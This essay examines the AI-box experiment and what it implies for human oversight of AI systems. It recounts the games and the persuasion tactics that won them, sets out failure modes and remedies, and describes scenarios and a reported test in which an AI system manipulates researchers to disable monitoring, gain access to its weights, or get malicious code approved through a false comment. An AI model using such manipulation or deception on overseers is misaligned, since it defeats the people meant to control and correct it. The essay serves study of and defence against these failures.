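# Persuadable gatekeepers and what they mean for human oversight of AI

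## The AI-box argument and where people approve AI decisions today

The AI box is a thought experiment about containing a dangerous artificial intelligence. Engineers run the system on a computer with no network connection and no control over machinery, and let it exchange text with one person who has the power to release it. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the forum where much of the debate took place, divides the problem into two questions: whether anyone can cut such a system off from the world, and whether anyone can stop it from persuading its human contact to let it out. The AI-box argument concerns the second question. If the system can get out only through a person, containment depends on that person's resolve, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find the words to change the person's mind.

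The person at the terminal is usually called the gatekeeper. In a wider sense, which matters more today, a gatekeeper is anyone whose agreement an AI system, or those acting for it, needs before something can happen. A programmer who clicks "allow" when a coding assistant asks to delete a file is a gatekeeper, and so is an official who decides whether a company may sell a diagnostic program to hospitals.

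### Yudkowsky's role-play

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the thought experiment into a game in 2002. People kept telling him that they would leave an AI sealed up until it had convinced them it was safe, and that nothing it typed could persuade them to release it if they had decided not to. He offered to play the AI over a private chat channel and to pay them if he failed. On a mailing list that year, he wrote that he wanted to show these people they were wrong about what could persuade them.

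The first two games had almost no rules beyond secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, and later players mostly started from it. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate freely inside the game but may not use real-world bribes or threats. The only money at stake is what the AI player pays after losing, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

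A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily chooses it. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to another question, or by persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could plainly use to escape. The game therefore tests only whether the AI player can persuade the gatekeeper to choose release, which is a narrower question than whether the box would hold.

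Other rules weaken the gatekeeper. A single gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends or demand that the AI face a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can skip the story forward a week and keep talking. The AI player also supplies the result of any test, so the gatekeeper cannot discover that a promised cancer cure kills patients. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an AI player's account of a loss, said that with a real boxed AI he would sleep on any plausible argument and discuss it with other clever people, which the game doesn't allow. Yudkowsky listed variants with several gatekeepers, and one in which trickery counts, but left them for others to try.

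### The record of wins and losses

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more, played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He thought most of these people were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first of the three, lost the next two and stopped playing. Justin Corwin played 26 games, with no time limit and with subjects he had approached himself. LessWrong does not give an exact tally for Corwin, but reports that he and Yudkowsky both persuaded gatekeepers to release them in many games and failed in others.

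The best-documented player after them is a LessWrong member who writes as Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, posted that September, he reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and published stricter rules requiring the gatekeeper to read and consider what the AI player writes instead of typing "k" after every message. He then lost two more games as the AI, against the two people who had bid the most to play him, and later won a second game as the AI. He gives his record as three wins and three losses, which appears to include the game he won as gatekeeper.

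Almost all of these conversations are secret. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one game in detail and includes a log, published with the gatekeeper's consent and partly reconstructed from memory. The gatekeeper, who used the name Tarwedge, had put his chance of losing at 0% and planned to run down the clock by asking questions, which worked for most of the session. Then pinkgothic, playing the AI, got him to discuss whether the AI should be let out. Pinkgothic argued that keeping a thinking being in something like sensory deprivation is cruel and wears down its ability to think. The project could undo that damage by restoring the AI from a backup, but then the AI could not know whether this had already happened, perhaps many times. It begged the gatekeeper to say that it was the first copy. Tarwedge ran out of replies and released it after two hours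 and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed deadline, which he had not thought to check.

A colleague of pinkgothic's reviewed the session and accepted it as a win. Her one reservation was that the two players had agreed beforehand on a backstory in which competent engineers had built the AI. She thought this might have made Tarwedge a little more trusting, though probably not enough to decide the result.

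More recently, Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* described giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. Datawitch had at first declined to play because losing seemed impossible. But the frustrated AI player mentioned above lost, as did the one in *Gatekeeper Victory*, who had tried to bluff the gatekeeper about how much preparation had gone into the game. Excluding Corwin's series, gatekeepers released the AI in seven of the fifteen games in these accounts.

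### Why the record is weak evidence

People are much more likely to write up a gatekeeper's surprising defeat than an uneventful win, so those results shouldn't be read as roughly even odds. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Several commenters under Datawitch's post said they had won as gatekeeper, and one suspected that predictable wins like his own go unreported. In 2013 Tuxedage believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players who had ever won, out of a great many games, and he advised gatekeepers that they ought to win by default.

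The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's early policy was to play only against people who advocated AI boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Tuxedage chose opponents by how much they bid. Nobody selected gatekeepers for reliability, as a laboratory or prison would, or trained them for the job.

Secrecy makes all this hard to check. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts private because he expected readers to look at whatever had worked and decide that it would not have worked on them. That is a fair worry, but without the transcripts an outsider cannot tell whether a gatekeeper was overwhelmed, was never very committed, or wanted to help publicise the dangers of AI. Hal Finney (2002), replying on the mailing list where Yudkowsky had announced his protocol, was impressed by the results but still wondered how firmly the two gatekeepers had held their positions. A published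 log helps with this, and pinkgothic's is a persuasive record of someone being worn down, but it is only a single example.

The stakes also differ, since every gatekeeper in the game knew that typing the words would free nobody. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes a good comparison with a prison guard. If Yudkowsky really can talk his way out of a box half the time, he should be able to talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, and hardly anyone believes he could. The guard has a job to lose and a procedure to follow. However, a person of ordinary intelligence played the AI in every game and had only an evening, while a real system might be far more persuasive and might have months. These differences bias the release rate in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the rate in the game can't be used to estimate the rate for a real guard.

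The games are better evidence about how people judge themselves. Tarwedge put his chance of losing at zero and lost. Two gatekeepers beat Tuxedage in 2013. One of them, Alexei, had given him a 2% chance of winning and the other had given him less than 1%, but both said afterwards that they had come close to giving in. Alexei concluded that failing to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are. That seems right, and a handful of honest games is enough to support it.

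### Four gatekeepers at work

Developers mostly no longer keep AI systems on sealed computers. Datawitch noted that OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launch. But a commenter under the same post observed that people at the leading AI companies still read what a new model writes and decide whether it is fit to interact with the outside world. He suspected that many of them overestimate how well they can resist being fooled. Several kinds of people now do the guard's job.

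When a human is in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only in the second arrangement. A person on the loop is therefore not quite a gatekeeper, because the system does not need their approval, though someone could still talk them out of stopping it. Many products let a user switch from the first arrangement to the second with a single setting that allows all further actions of a certain type.

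The most common gatekeeper is the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The user approves individual actions, such as installing a package, overwriting a file or sending an email. On a busy afternoon, the user can get dozens of requests and give each a few seconds of attention. Most wrong approvals do little harm because the user can restore a file or undo an edit. But the user cannot reverse the action if the agent has sent a password to a stranger or wiped the only copy of a database.

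Expert reviewers look at finished work. A software engineer may read several batches of AI-written code in a day before merging them into a product, while a safety researcher may spend weeks on the test results of one new model. If the engineer wrongly approves code, a flaw can stay in the product for months until someone runs into it or an attacker finds it. Safety researchers often advise rather than decide, so when one wrongly reports that a model has no problems, someone more senior approves it based on that report.

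That more senior person is usually an executive, sometimes answering to a board of directors, who approves releasing a model, offering it to more customers, or starting the next large training run. They make such decisions perhaps a few times a year, largely from summaries written by their own staff. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw a bad release, but by then customers depend on it and some of the harm may be done. The company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone may have a copy.

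Regulators decide least often and for the most people. In some fields, companies need their approval to sell a product. The United States Food and Drug Administration, for example, clears AI-based medical devices before they can be sold. Few governments require a licence to release a general-purpose model, so regulators tend to approve these models less directly, such as by accepting a company's safety report or writing an exemption into a rule. An approval can take months or years. A mistaken one can cover a whole class of products, and reversing it may take new legislation or a court case.

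These people also have very different conversations. The user deals with the AI system directly, much as the gatekeeper in the thought experiment does. A board member mostly hears from employees, and a regulator from lawyers and lobbyists, who may have used AI to prepare their case. All four can also make mistakes without anyone persuading them, because they are tired or uninformed. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper was alone and had a single conversation about a single request whose meaning was clear, so a weakness imagined for that gatekeeper may not apply to all four.

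## Five ways a human check can fail

Persuadability is the chance that someone argues a gatekeeper into granting a request the gatekeeper ought to refuse, when the gatekeeper knows what the request is. It depends on the gatekeeper, the request and the person arguing, so no gatekeeper has a single level of it. Whether a gatekeeper ought to refuse depends on what the check is meant to prevent, not on what the gatekeeper believed at the time.

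Persuasion is one of five ways a human check can fail. Suppose a coding agent wants to read a developer's whole home directory when it needs only one folder. The developer might understand this and object, then let the agent talk them out of the objection (persuasion). The prompt might mention only one folder, so that the developer approves more access than they realize (deception). The developer might click "allow" without reading (inattention), or see that the request is excessive and approve it anyway because a manager wants the work finished tonight (pressure). Or the agent might find another route to the files and never ask (bypass).

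*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does, which a broken stop button would take away. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see the risk and what would avert it. The third is self-control, which includes staying attentive, and watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles might be too dull for anyone to do that. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

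Bypass removes causal power, deception removes epistemic access and inattention is a lapse of self-control. Pressure can affect either self-control or intentions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the four conditions as targets for an attacker and classes a threat as a loss of self-control, because someone else is then steering the overseer's actions. A bribe is better described as changing the overseer's intentions.

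None of the four conditions is specifically about persuasion. A gatekeeper can meet all of them when a conversation starts and still approve the wrong thing at the end. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the gatekeeper lost epistemic access during the conversation, since they no longer know the risk is there. That seems fair, but it means a gatekeeper who is well informed at the start may not be by the end.

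### What the box game leaves out

Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game remove most of the other failures. They ban real bribes and threats, which rules out pressure, and they ban tricking the gatekeeper into a release, which rules out deception about the request. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, so bypass is impossible in the game, although Yudkowsky noted that with lax security a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone. The gatekeeper must also keep talking, which limits inattention.

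This last rule makes the gatekeeper's job harder. Nothing happens in the game until the gatekeeper chooses to release the AI, so a gatekeeper who stops paying attention is quite safe. But a developer who clicks through permission prompts without paying attention may approve something harmful.

The AI player is allowed to lie about nearly everything except what the gatekeeper is agreeing to, so the persuasion the game tests can include a lot of dishonesty.

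### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also define persuasion broadly, as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. They distinguish it from coercion, which works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence.

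They divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. It can work outside the person's awareness, or stir up a feeling that they notice but that overrides their judgement. They define deception as manipulation that plants a false belief.

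That is wider than the deception in the folder example. If the agent lies about which files it will read, the developer does not know what they are approving, and an accurate prompt would fix the problem. An accurate prompt does not help if the agent lies about why it needs the files, because the developer already knows what they are approving and approves it for a bad reason. This kind of lie therefore belongs under persuadability.

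El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. Pinkgothic's winning plea in the box game also mixed the two, making a serious argument that isolation is cruel but delivering it partly as begging.

Rational persuasion can also cause harm. Someone may give a carer excellent reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Calling an argument rational or manipulative describes how it persuaded the gatekeeper, not whether the gatekeeper should have agreed.

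### Four hard cases

A gatekeeper can be at fault for yielding to an argument that contains no false statements. Suppose a prisoner persuades a guard to release him using only true statements. The check has worked if the prisoner is innocent and the guard's job includes releasing innocent prisoners. It has failed if the argument left out something decisive, as with the allergy, or if the guard had no authority to decide the question, since even a sound argument for acquittal should be made to a court.

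Now suppose the argument is valid but starts from a false premise. An agent tells a programmer that deleting the old copy will lose nothing because the backup is complete, but the backup is only half finished. This is persuasion, because the programmer knew they were approving a deletion. A rough test is to ask what the gatekeeper would say afterwards. "I never agreed to that" points to deception about the request, while "I agreed to that, but for a bad reason" points to persuasion. The test is less clear for technical requests, because a user may read every character of a command without understanding what it will do, and so not really know what they are approving.

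A guard who obeys a superior has usually yielded to pressure. They may think the release is a mistake but carry it out because they would lose their job if they refused. Some guards, though, take the order as evidence that the superior knows something they don't, which is closer to persuasion. A useful test is whether the guard would still open the door if the superior withdrew the order but the arguments for release stayed the same. If the organisation's rules let the superior decide, the superior is the gatekeeper and the guard only carries out the decision.

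Approval fatigue is the decline of attention in someone who must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. A user who clicks yes on the fortieth prompt has normally stopped paying attention to the requests and would have approved something far worse. A user might instead decide, after 39 harmless requests, that the agent is trustworthy. A system could behave well 39 times to encourage that conclusion, and the user's mistake would then look more like the result of persuasion, even though nobody had stated an argument.

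### Remedies

Each failure needs its own remedy, and someone who applies only one can leave another failure exactly as it was.

| Failure | A remedy that fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Check the claims independently, or take advice from outside the conversation | The system acts without asking |
| Deception about the request | Show the exact action and its effects, using a source the requester does not control | The gatekeeper does not read it |
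| Inattention | Send fewer requests, and let fixed rules settle the routine ones | An attentive gatekeeper gives in to a superior |
| Pressure or incentives | Protect the gatekeeper's job and pay from the outcome | An independent gatekeeper believes a bad argument |
| Bypass | Make the action technically impossible without approval | The gatekeeper approves it |

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a remedy for persuasion. They had 120 people each discuss four decisions with an AI system, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, it was a coding agent trying to get access to the participant's home directory. Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. Participants' decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4%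 with it. Both figures include any people who would have made the same choice unprompted.

The warden can only give advice, so it could not have stopped the coding agent from taking the files without asking. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, can prevent that, but it offers no protection once the agent has convinced the user to open it.

Better screens and controls have limits too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) advises interface designers on meeting Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Some remedies for one failure also make another worse. A prompt that lists every effect of a command makes deception harder, but it is longer, so fewer people will read it when they are busy.

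### The dilemma of responsiveness

Persuasion is harder to remove than the other failures because it comes from something that a gatekeeper needs. The argument runs as follows:

1. A check is useful only if good reasons can move the gatekeeper.
2. Gatekeepers have to judge reasons by how convincing they seem, and some bad reasons seem as convincing as good ones.
3. Someone who wants a wrong approval can find some of these bad reasons and present them.
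4. Therefore, any useful gatekeeper will sometimes grant what they ought to refuse.

The claim that a check needs to respond to reasons is mostly right. A permanent ban could replace a gatekeeper who always says no, and a gatekeeper who always says yes checks nothing. A permanent ban can be useful, but nobody benefits from an AI system that nobody may ever approve. It is less obvious that the reasons have to be arguments. A bank clerk might pay out only when two signatures match, whatever the customer says. This clerk is very hard to persuade, but a forger can still deceive them.

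How well people can judge reasons depends heavily on the subject. A mathematician who checks proofs line by line will reject nearly all bad ones, however eloquent the presentation. A board member hearing about an unfamiliar safety test has no comparable method and may have to go by whether the explanation sounds sensible. How easily someone can find a convincing bad reason depends on their skill and how many attempts they get.

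So the conclusion holds for most gatekeepers, but "sometimes" could mean once a day or once in a career. The dilemma is a trade-off, and Wachowiak and colleagues measured one version of it. Their warden cut the success of systems with a hidden goal by 35 percentage points. It also cut the success of honest systems by 8.6 points, because some participants became suspicious of good advice. In a hiring decision, it tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. The loss was less serious in the file scenario, because people who refused broad access usually offered the agent narrower access, such as to a single file.

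On those figures, if honest and dishonest systems are equally common, the warden prevents about four bad decisions for every good one it spoils. If honest systems are more than about four times as common as dishonest ones, it spoils more good decisions than it prevents bad ones. It could still be worth having, because handing over a home directory may do far more harm than refusing a sensible request.

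### Ignoring arguments

One reply to the dilemma is that people who cannot judge arguments on a subject should not be persuaded by them. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radical rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. The cycle ended when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. They could not all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

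Alexander justifies this by pointing out that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. Suppose a guard hears 100 requests and should grant 10 of them. Nine of those 10 come with a convincing argument, and so does the same proportion of the bad requests, which is 81 out of 90. The guard should then grant only 9 of the 90 convincing requests, or 10%, the same share as before hearing any arguments. If the guard were expert enough to find only 9 of the bad requests convincing, half of the convincing requests would be good ones, and listening to the arguments would help.

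The philosopher Saul Kripke reached a more general version of the policy in a 1972 lecture, through an argument now called the dogmatism paradox. Suppose a guard knows that a confined AI is dangerous. Any evidence that the AI is safe must then be misleading, and the guard can work this out in advance. So if the guard wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one, they should resolve now to ignore any future evidence that the AI is safe. Most people find this conclusion absurd, although each step looks reasonable.

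The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* sets out the standard answer, which comes from Gilbert Harman. A woman knows that her car is in the car park. Then a reliable colleague reports seeing one just like it towed away. Before the report, she knew that any such evidence would be misleading. After hearing it, she may no longer know where her car is, and if so, she no longer knows that the report is misleading. Kripke replied that he had meant a resolution made in advance. Someone who makes sure never to hear the colleague's report will keep the belief, and a guard can do much the same by refusing to talk to the AI.

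*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) accepts that people may ignore evidence against something they actually know, if they care only about keeping a true belief. Similarly, an airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous can skip the X-ray. The paper admits that guards seldom know this without screening the passenger, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the argument at work. A gatekeeper who knows and one who is merely sure will feel equally entitled to stop listening. The philosopher Michael Veber worried that people who adopt this policy will also ignore evidence that they wrongly think is misleading.

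Alexander's version is easier for gatekeepers to use, because they only have to recognise when they are poor judges of a subject. In practice, he applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. A guard may also have good reason not to hear every argument. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering more evidence is the best policy when doing so has negligible drawbacks, but listening to a skilled manipulator may have serious ones.

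A gatekeeper can have a policy and still fail to stick to it. Tuxedage reminded gatekeepers in the box game that they didn't have to be logical, but several gave in anyway.

The policy also preserves the default outcome. When a person's approval is needed, the default is normally refusal, which is often safe. But a system that runs by itself will keep running unless the person monitoring it steps in. If that person follows the policy and ignores a colleague's argument that something has gone wrong, the policy has made them a worse check.

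A reviewer who by default dismisses every clever objection to a safety test will also dismiss the correct ones. Alexander concedes that only people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In his account, doctors handle this problem by distrusting exciting new results while dedicated institutions sift the studies and tell them what to conclude. A guard could likewise refuse on the spot and pass the argument to someone with the time and knowledge to test it. That person would have to be open to good reasons, and so to some convincing bad ones, but could at least check the claims before answering.

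## The argument from the box to all human oversight

The AI-box argument is about one guard and one sealed computer, but it is easy to extend. If a clever enough system could talk its way past a guard whose only job is to refuse, it could presumably talk its way past a busy programmer or a regulator too. Set out in full, the extended argument runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system can bring some gatekeepers to grant what they ought to refuse.
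2. The people who approve agents' actions, review AI work, sit on company boards and regulate the industry resemble the guard in the ways that matter.
3. The system can reach these people and has a reason to try.
4. One wrong approval is enough to do the damage, and nobody can undo it.
5. Nothing else catches the mistake.
6. Therefore, human approval gives no protection against such a system.

Premise 1 has some support, because participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment often made decisions in line with an AI system's hidden goal. The argument depends mostly on the other four premises.

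### The case for extending it

Yudkowsky opens his account of the box game with a dialogue between someone who wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware and someone who thinks this would fail against an AI far more intelligent than a human. "It doesn't matter how much security you put on the box," the second speaker says, because "humans are not secure." The first cannot see how an AI could make him let it out against his will, and the second replies that it would make him want to. On this view, a guard's resolve is no defence because the AI can change what the guard wants by talking to him.

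The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote in almost the same words that "Human beings are not secure systems". He also counts more people as gatekeepers, namely the programmers while they develop the system and possibly its owner afterwards. He lists social manipulation among the skills that would give an AI power, and it covers persuading both gatekeepers and "states and organizations". Anyone who thinks a system could use that skill on its programmers needs some reason to think it would fail on a regulator.

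Bostrom's discussion of isolation is the best support for the extended argument. A completely isolated system would be useless, because it would have no effect on the outside world. But the system has a way to influence anyone who observes it. For example, it might malfunction in whatever way made engineers most likely to switch it back on. So people can benefit from a system only if its output reaches someone, and an overseer is one of the people it reaches.

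Extending the result from human players to AI takes little further argument. In slides on containing an advanced AI, Babcock noted that people had won the box game while playing the AI, and that a superintelligence "should do just as well or better" as long as it can talk with a human.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes how this might happen inside an AI laboratory. In its scenario, a system uses past conversations with researchers to tailor its arguments to each of them. When they hesitate to turn off monitoring, it points to its good record and says that every day of delay could mean preventable suffering. It gradually gains an informal network of advocates who believe they are advancing safety. Eventually it may persuade researchers to give it access to its own weights, supposedly to help with safety evaluations.

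In a scenario from *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), an engineer called David Reyes has worked for months with a coding assistant called Sphinx. He points out that a type of data file can run code as it loads. Sphinx agrees that caution is sensible, but says that the danger applies only to untrusted files and that the company's own build system generates this one. David is careful and knowledgeable enough to raise the right objection, but he gets a plausible answer. The scenario is invented, so it shows what a failure could look like, not how often one would happen.

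### The lone guard

Security-minded critics of the box game reply that nobody competent would build the box that way. In their view, an organisation that believes a system is dangerous and persuasive should at least have several people present at every conversation and require many of them to agree before a release. It should also vet the guards and replace any who start to waver. The critics accept that the game tested an arrangement some people had proposed, but they think it was a bad arrangement.

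Bostrom lists similar precautions against sabotage of an AI project by a disloyal employee, including background checks, software that records every change to the code, and several independent monitors and auditors. He thinks controlling a superintelligence will also require new techniques. But an employee whom the AI has persuaded can do much the same damage as a disloyal one, so the ordinary precautions should help with both.

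Defenders of the extended argument answer that a committee is only several persuadable people, and that a system could start with the weakest member and use that person to win over the rest. This is possible, but a committee could still be harder to persuade than one person, depending on how often its members would make the same mistake. The games cannot settle this, though one variant that Yudkowsky left for others to try would let the AI speak secretly to any member of a committee, who could then report the conversation truthfully or falsely to the others.

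### How the four gatekeepers compare with the guard

According to premise 2, the guard resembles four kinds of people whose jobs have little in common. The table compares their usual situations on five points, though practice varies between organisations.

| | Guard in the box game | User of an agent | Expert reviewer | Executive or board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | One release | Up to dozens a day | Several a day for code, far fewer for whole models | A few a year | Few, but each may cover many products |
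| Can someone reverse a wrong approval? | No | Usually | Often, once someone finds the flaw | Yes if the company runs the model, no if it has published the weights | Yes, but slowly |
| Secrecy | Complete | Nobody else is usually watching, though software can keep a log | Colleagues can read the same work | Several people hear the case | Officials keep records and may publish them |
| Time to consult others | None | Seconds in practice | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks | Months |
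| Who supplies the information | The AI | Mostly the agent | The AI, plus any tests the reviewer runs | Mostly the company's staff | Mostly the company, plus its critics and rivals |

On most of these points, the danger is smaller in real oversight than in the box. The guard is alone, and a single yes ends the game. A director can take a real week to think and spend it talking to people who have never dealt with the system. A regulator can commission a test and see the real result. The user of an agent is most like the guard, deciding alone and quickly from the agent's own description, but most of the user's mistakes are also the easiest to correct.

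In other respects, the box understates the danger. The guard knows that the AI is suspect and which request to refuse. A reviewer has to find the dangerous line in a large piece of code that mostly works, without being told that there is one. The user chose the agent because it was useful, and would like it to finish the job. Sphinx has helped David for months, while a box-game player has only an evening. The guard also loses nothing by refusing, while a board that refuses to release a model gives up revenue.

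The guard's position therefore only partly resembles that of an ordinary approver. In a single conversation, the approver may be easier to persuade because they have less reason to be suspicious. But their mistake is more likely to be discovered and, in most cases, less likely to be permanent.

### Reach and motive

An agent can argue with its user directly, but it mostly reaches an expert reviewer through its work, including comments in the code and summaries of test results. A board or regulator usually hears the agent's arguments only if an employee or lobbyist repeats them. Babcock considered information safer when an AI controls it less directly, which suggests that boards and regulators are better protected than users. But a director may trust a familiar colleague more than any program, and a network of persuaded employees could exploit that trust.

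The company may also have its own reasons to persuade the gatekeeper. It wants permission to sell its product and will argue for that whether or not the AI system has any goal. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post urging more advocacy on AI, reports that industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI as civil society did in 2023. This is a large imbalance, but a count of meetings doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The Commission also heard from groups other than the companies, while the guard in the game hears only from the player who wants to be let out.

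It is less clear that the system has a reason to try. Wachowiak and colleagues gave their systems a hidden goal, so their experiment cannot show whether a system would acquire one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives a partial answer. It argues that using human judgements to align a model simply shifts the target of optimisation to the evaluator, and the model can score highly without doing what people intended. A model could learn in this way to write convincing summaries of poor work without having any plan. That is a much weaker motive than the one the box argument assumes. It might explain a slanted report, but not a long effort to get monitoring switched off.

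There has been at least one deliberate attempt. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code changes. A comment falsely claimed that the code was read-only, so the attempt relied partly on deception about the request and not only on persuasion.

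Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more general motive in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator, they expect that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first, and might need to manipulate them. This gives the system a reason to try to manipulate people, but it also implies that their refusal would matter for as long as it needed them.

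### One wrong approval

Bostrom thinks a release would be irreversible because a superintelligence might gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from getting its way. Since nobody could then correct the mistake, he insists that people have a method of control in place beforehand. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that has overwritten a file.

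Some approvals are harder to reverse than they look, because they remove the means of reversing later ones. Researchers who turn off monitoring can turn it on again in a minute, but only if they discover they need to. By then, the system may have copied its weights to another computer, and turning monitoring back on will not retrieve them.

Even a reliable gatekeeper may eventually make a mistake if there are enough chances. Suppose a user receives 100 harmful requests and has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one request makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of refusing all 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one wrong approval is therefore:

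1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The chance that the user wrongly approves at least one harmful request passes 50% at the 69th request. To keep that chance below 5% over all 100, the user would have to wrongly approve no more than about one harmful request in 2,000.

The result is very different if the errors are perfectly correlated, so that the user gets either all 100 requests wrong or none. This could happen if all the requests depend on one fact, such as whether a certain command is safe, and there is a 1% chance that the user is mistaken about it. The chance of at least one wrong approval then stays at 1%, but the average number of wrong approvals is one, the same as with independent errors. Correlation therefore helps if a single mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, but makes no difference on average if the damage adds up with each mistake. Real errors are probably somewhere between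 independent and perfectly correlated.

The 63% figure also depends on all 100 requests being harmful. If only one is, the chance of a wrong approval is 1%, however many harmless requests surround it, unless they tire the user and raise the error rate. A board that faces three bad release proposals in a year, with the same 1% error rate, has about a 3% chance of approving at least one. The calculation also assumes that refusals have no consequences for the system, but a user who catches one harmful request may uninstall the agent, and then the remaining requests will never arrive.

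### What else might catch the mistake

The rules of the game make premise 5 true. Outside the game, a sandbox may block an action that the user has approved, and a later reviewer may find the flaw that an earlier one missed. If an independent safeguard stops nine out of ten wrong approvals from doing harm, the 63% in the example falls to about 10%.

Bostrom proposes extra safeguards. One is a tripwire, which shuts the system down when it detects signs of dangerous activity. For example, engineers could install a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown if the AI tries to use it. But people have to keep such safeguards running, so a system that could not get past a tripwire might still persuade someone to remove it. The philosopher John Danaher, summarising Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that developers might lose patience with tripwires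 that keep interrupting their work and undermine them. Bostrom also warns that projects in a close race may skimp on precautions against disloyal staff.

The open-source case is evidence on both sides. A person caught the malicious code, so the human check worked. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* draws the more worrying lesson that good judgement, rather than a technical control, stopped the attempt, so security rested on "precisely what AI persuasion targets". Both readings seem right, because the maintainer was a good gatekeeper but a project's security should not depend on its maintainer judging well every time.

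Bostrom doubts that any tripwire would be reliable against a superintelligence, because people could not be sure that the system had no way around it. He told Popular Science that limits on what an AI can do may be useful early in development but would not hold a superintelligence "even for a short time".

This exposes a weakness in the extended argument, because "sufficiently capable" can mean different things in different premises. A system needs only moderate ability to persuade some people some of the time, and current systems may already have it. It would need far more to ensure that nothing else catches the mistake, because it would have to get past the sandbox, the logs, the tripwires and everyone who might notice. Evidence that today's systems can persuade people therefore supports premise 1 but gives almost no support to premise 5. Restricting the argument to superintelligence makes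 it more consistent, but then it has little bearing on a coding agent in 2026.

### Three different conclusions

The fact that people can be persuaded doesn't by itself make human checks worthless. A gatekeeper who wrongly grants 1% of harmful requests still refuses 99% of them. Those refusals are worthless only if the system can keep asking without penalty until it succeeds and a single success decides the outcome. Both conditions might hold for a lone guard facing a superintelligence, but they usually don't both hold for the user of a coding agent.

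A more modest conclusion is that no check should rest on one person. This assumes only that some gatekeepers sometimes give in, that some wrong approvals are serious and that another safeguard would catch some of them. It is close to the view of Bostrom, who says that a human gatekeeper cannot guarantee safety but "could serve as an auxiliary safety measure". He suggests making manipulation harder by restricting the AI to plain text or to yes-or-no answers. The other safeguard can be a technical limit instead of a second person, and some approvals don't need one. If a programmer can restore a file in a few seconds, one approver is enough.

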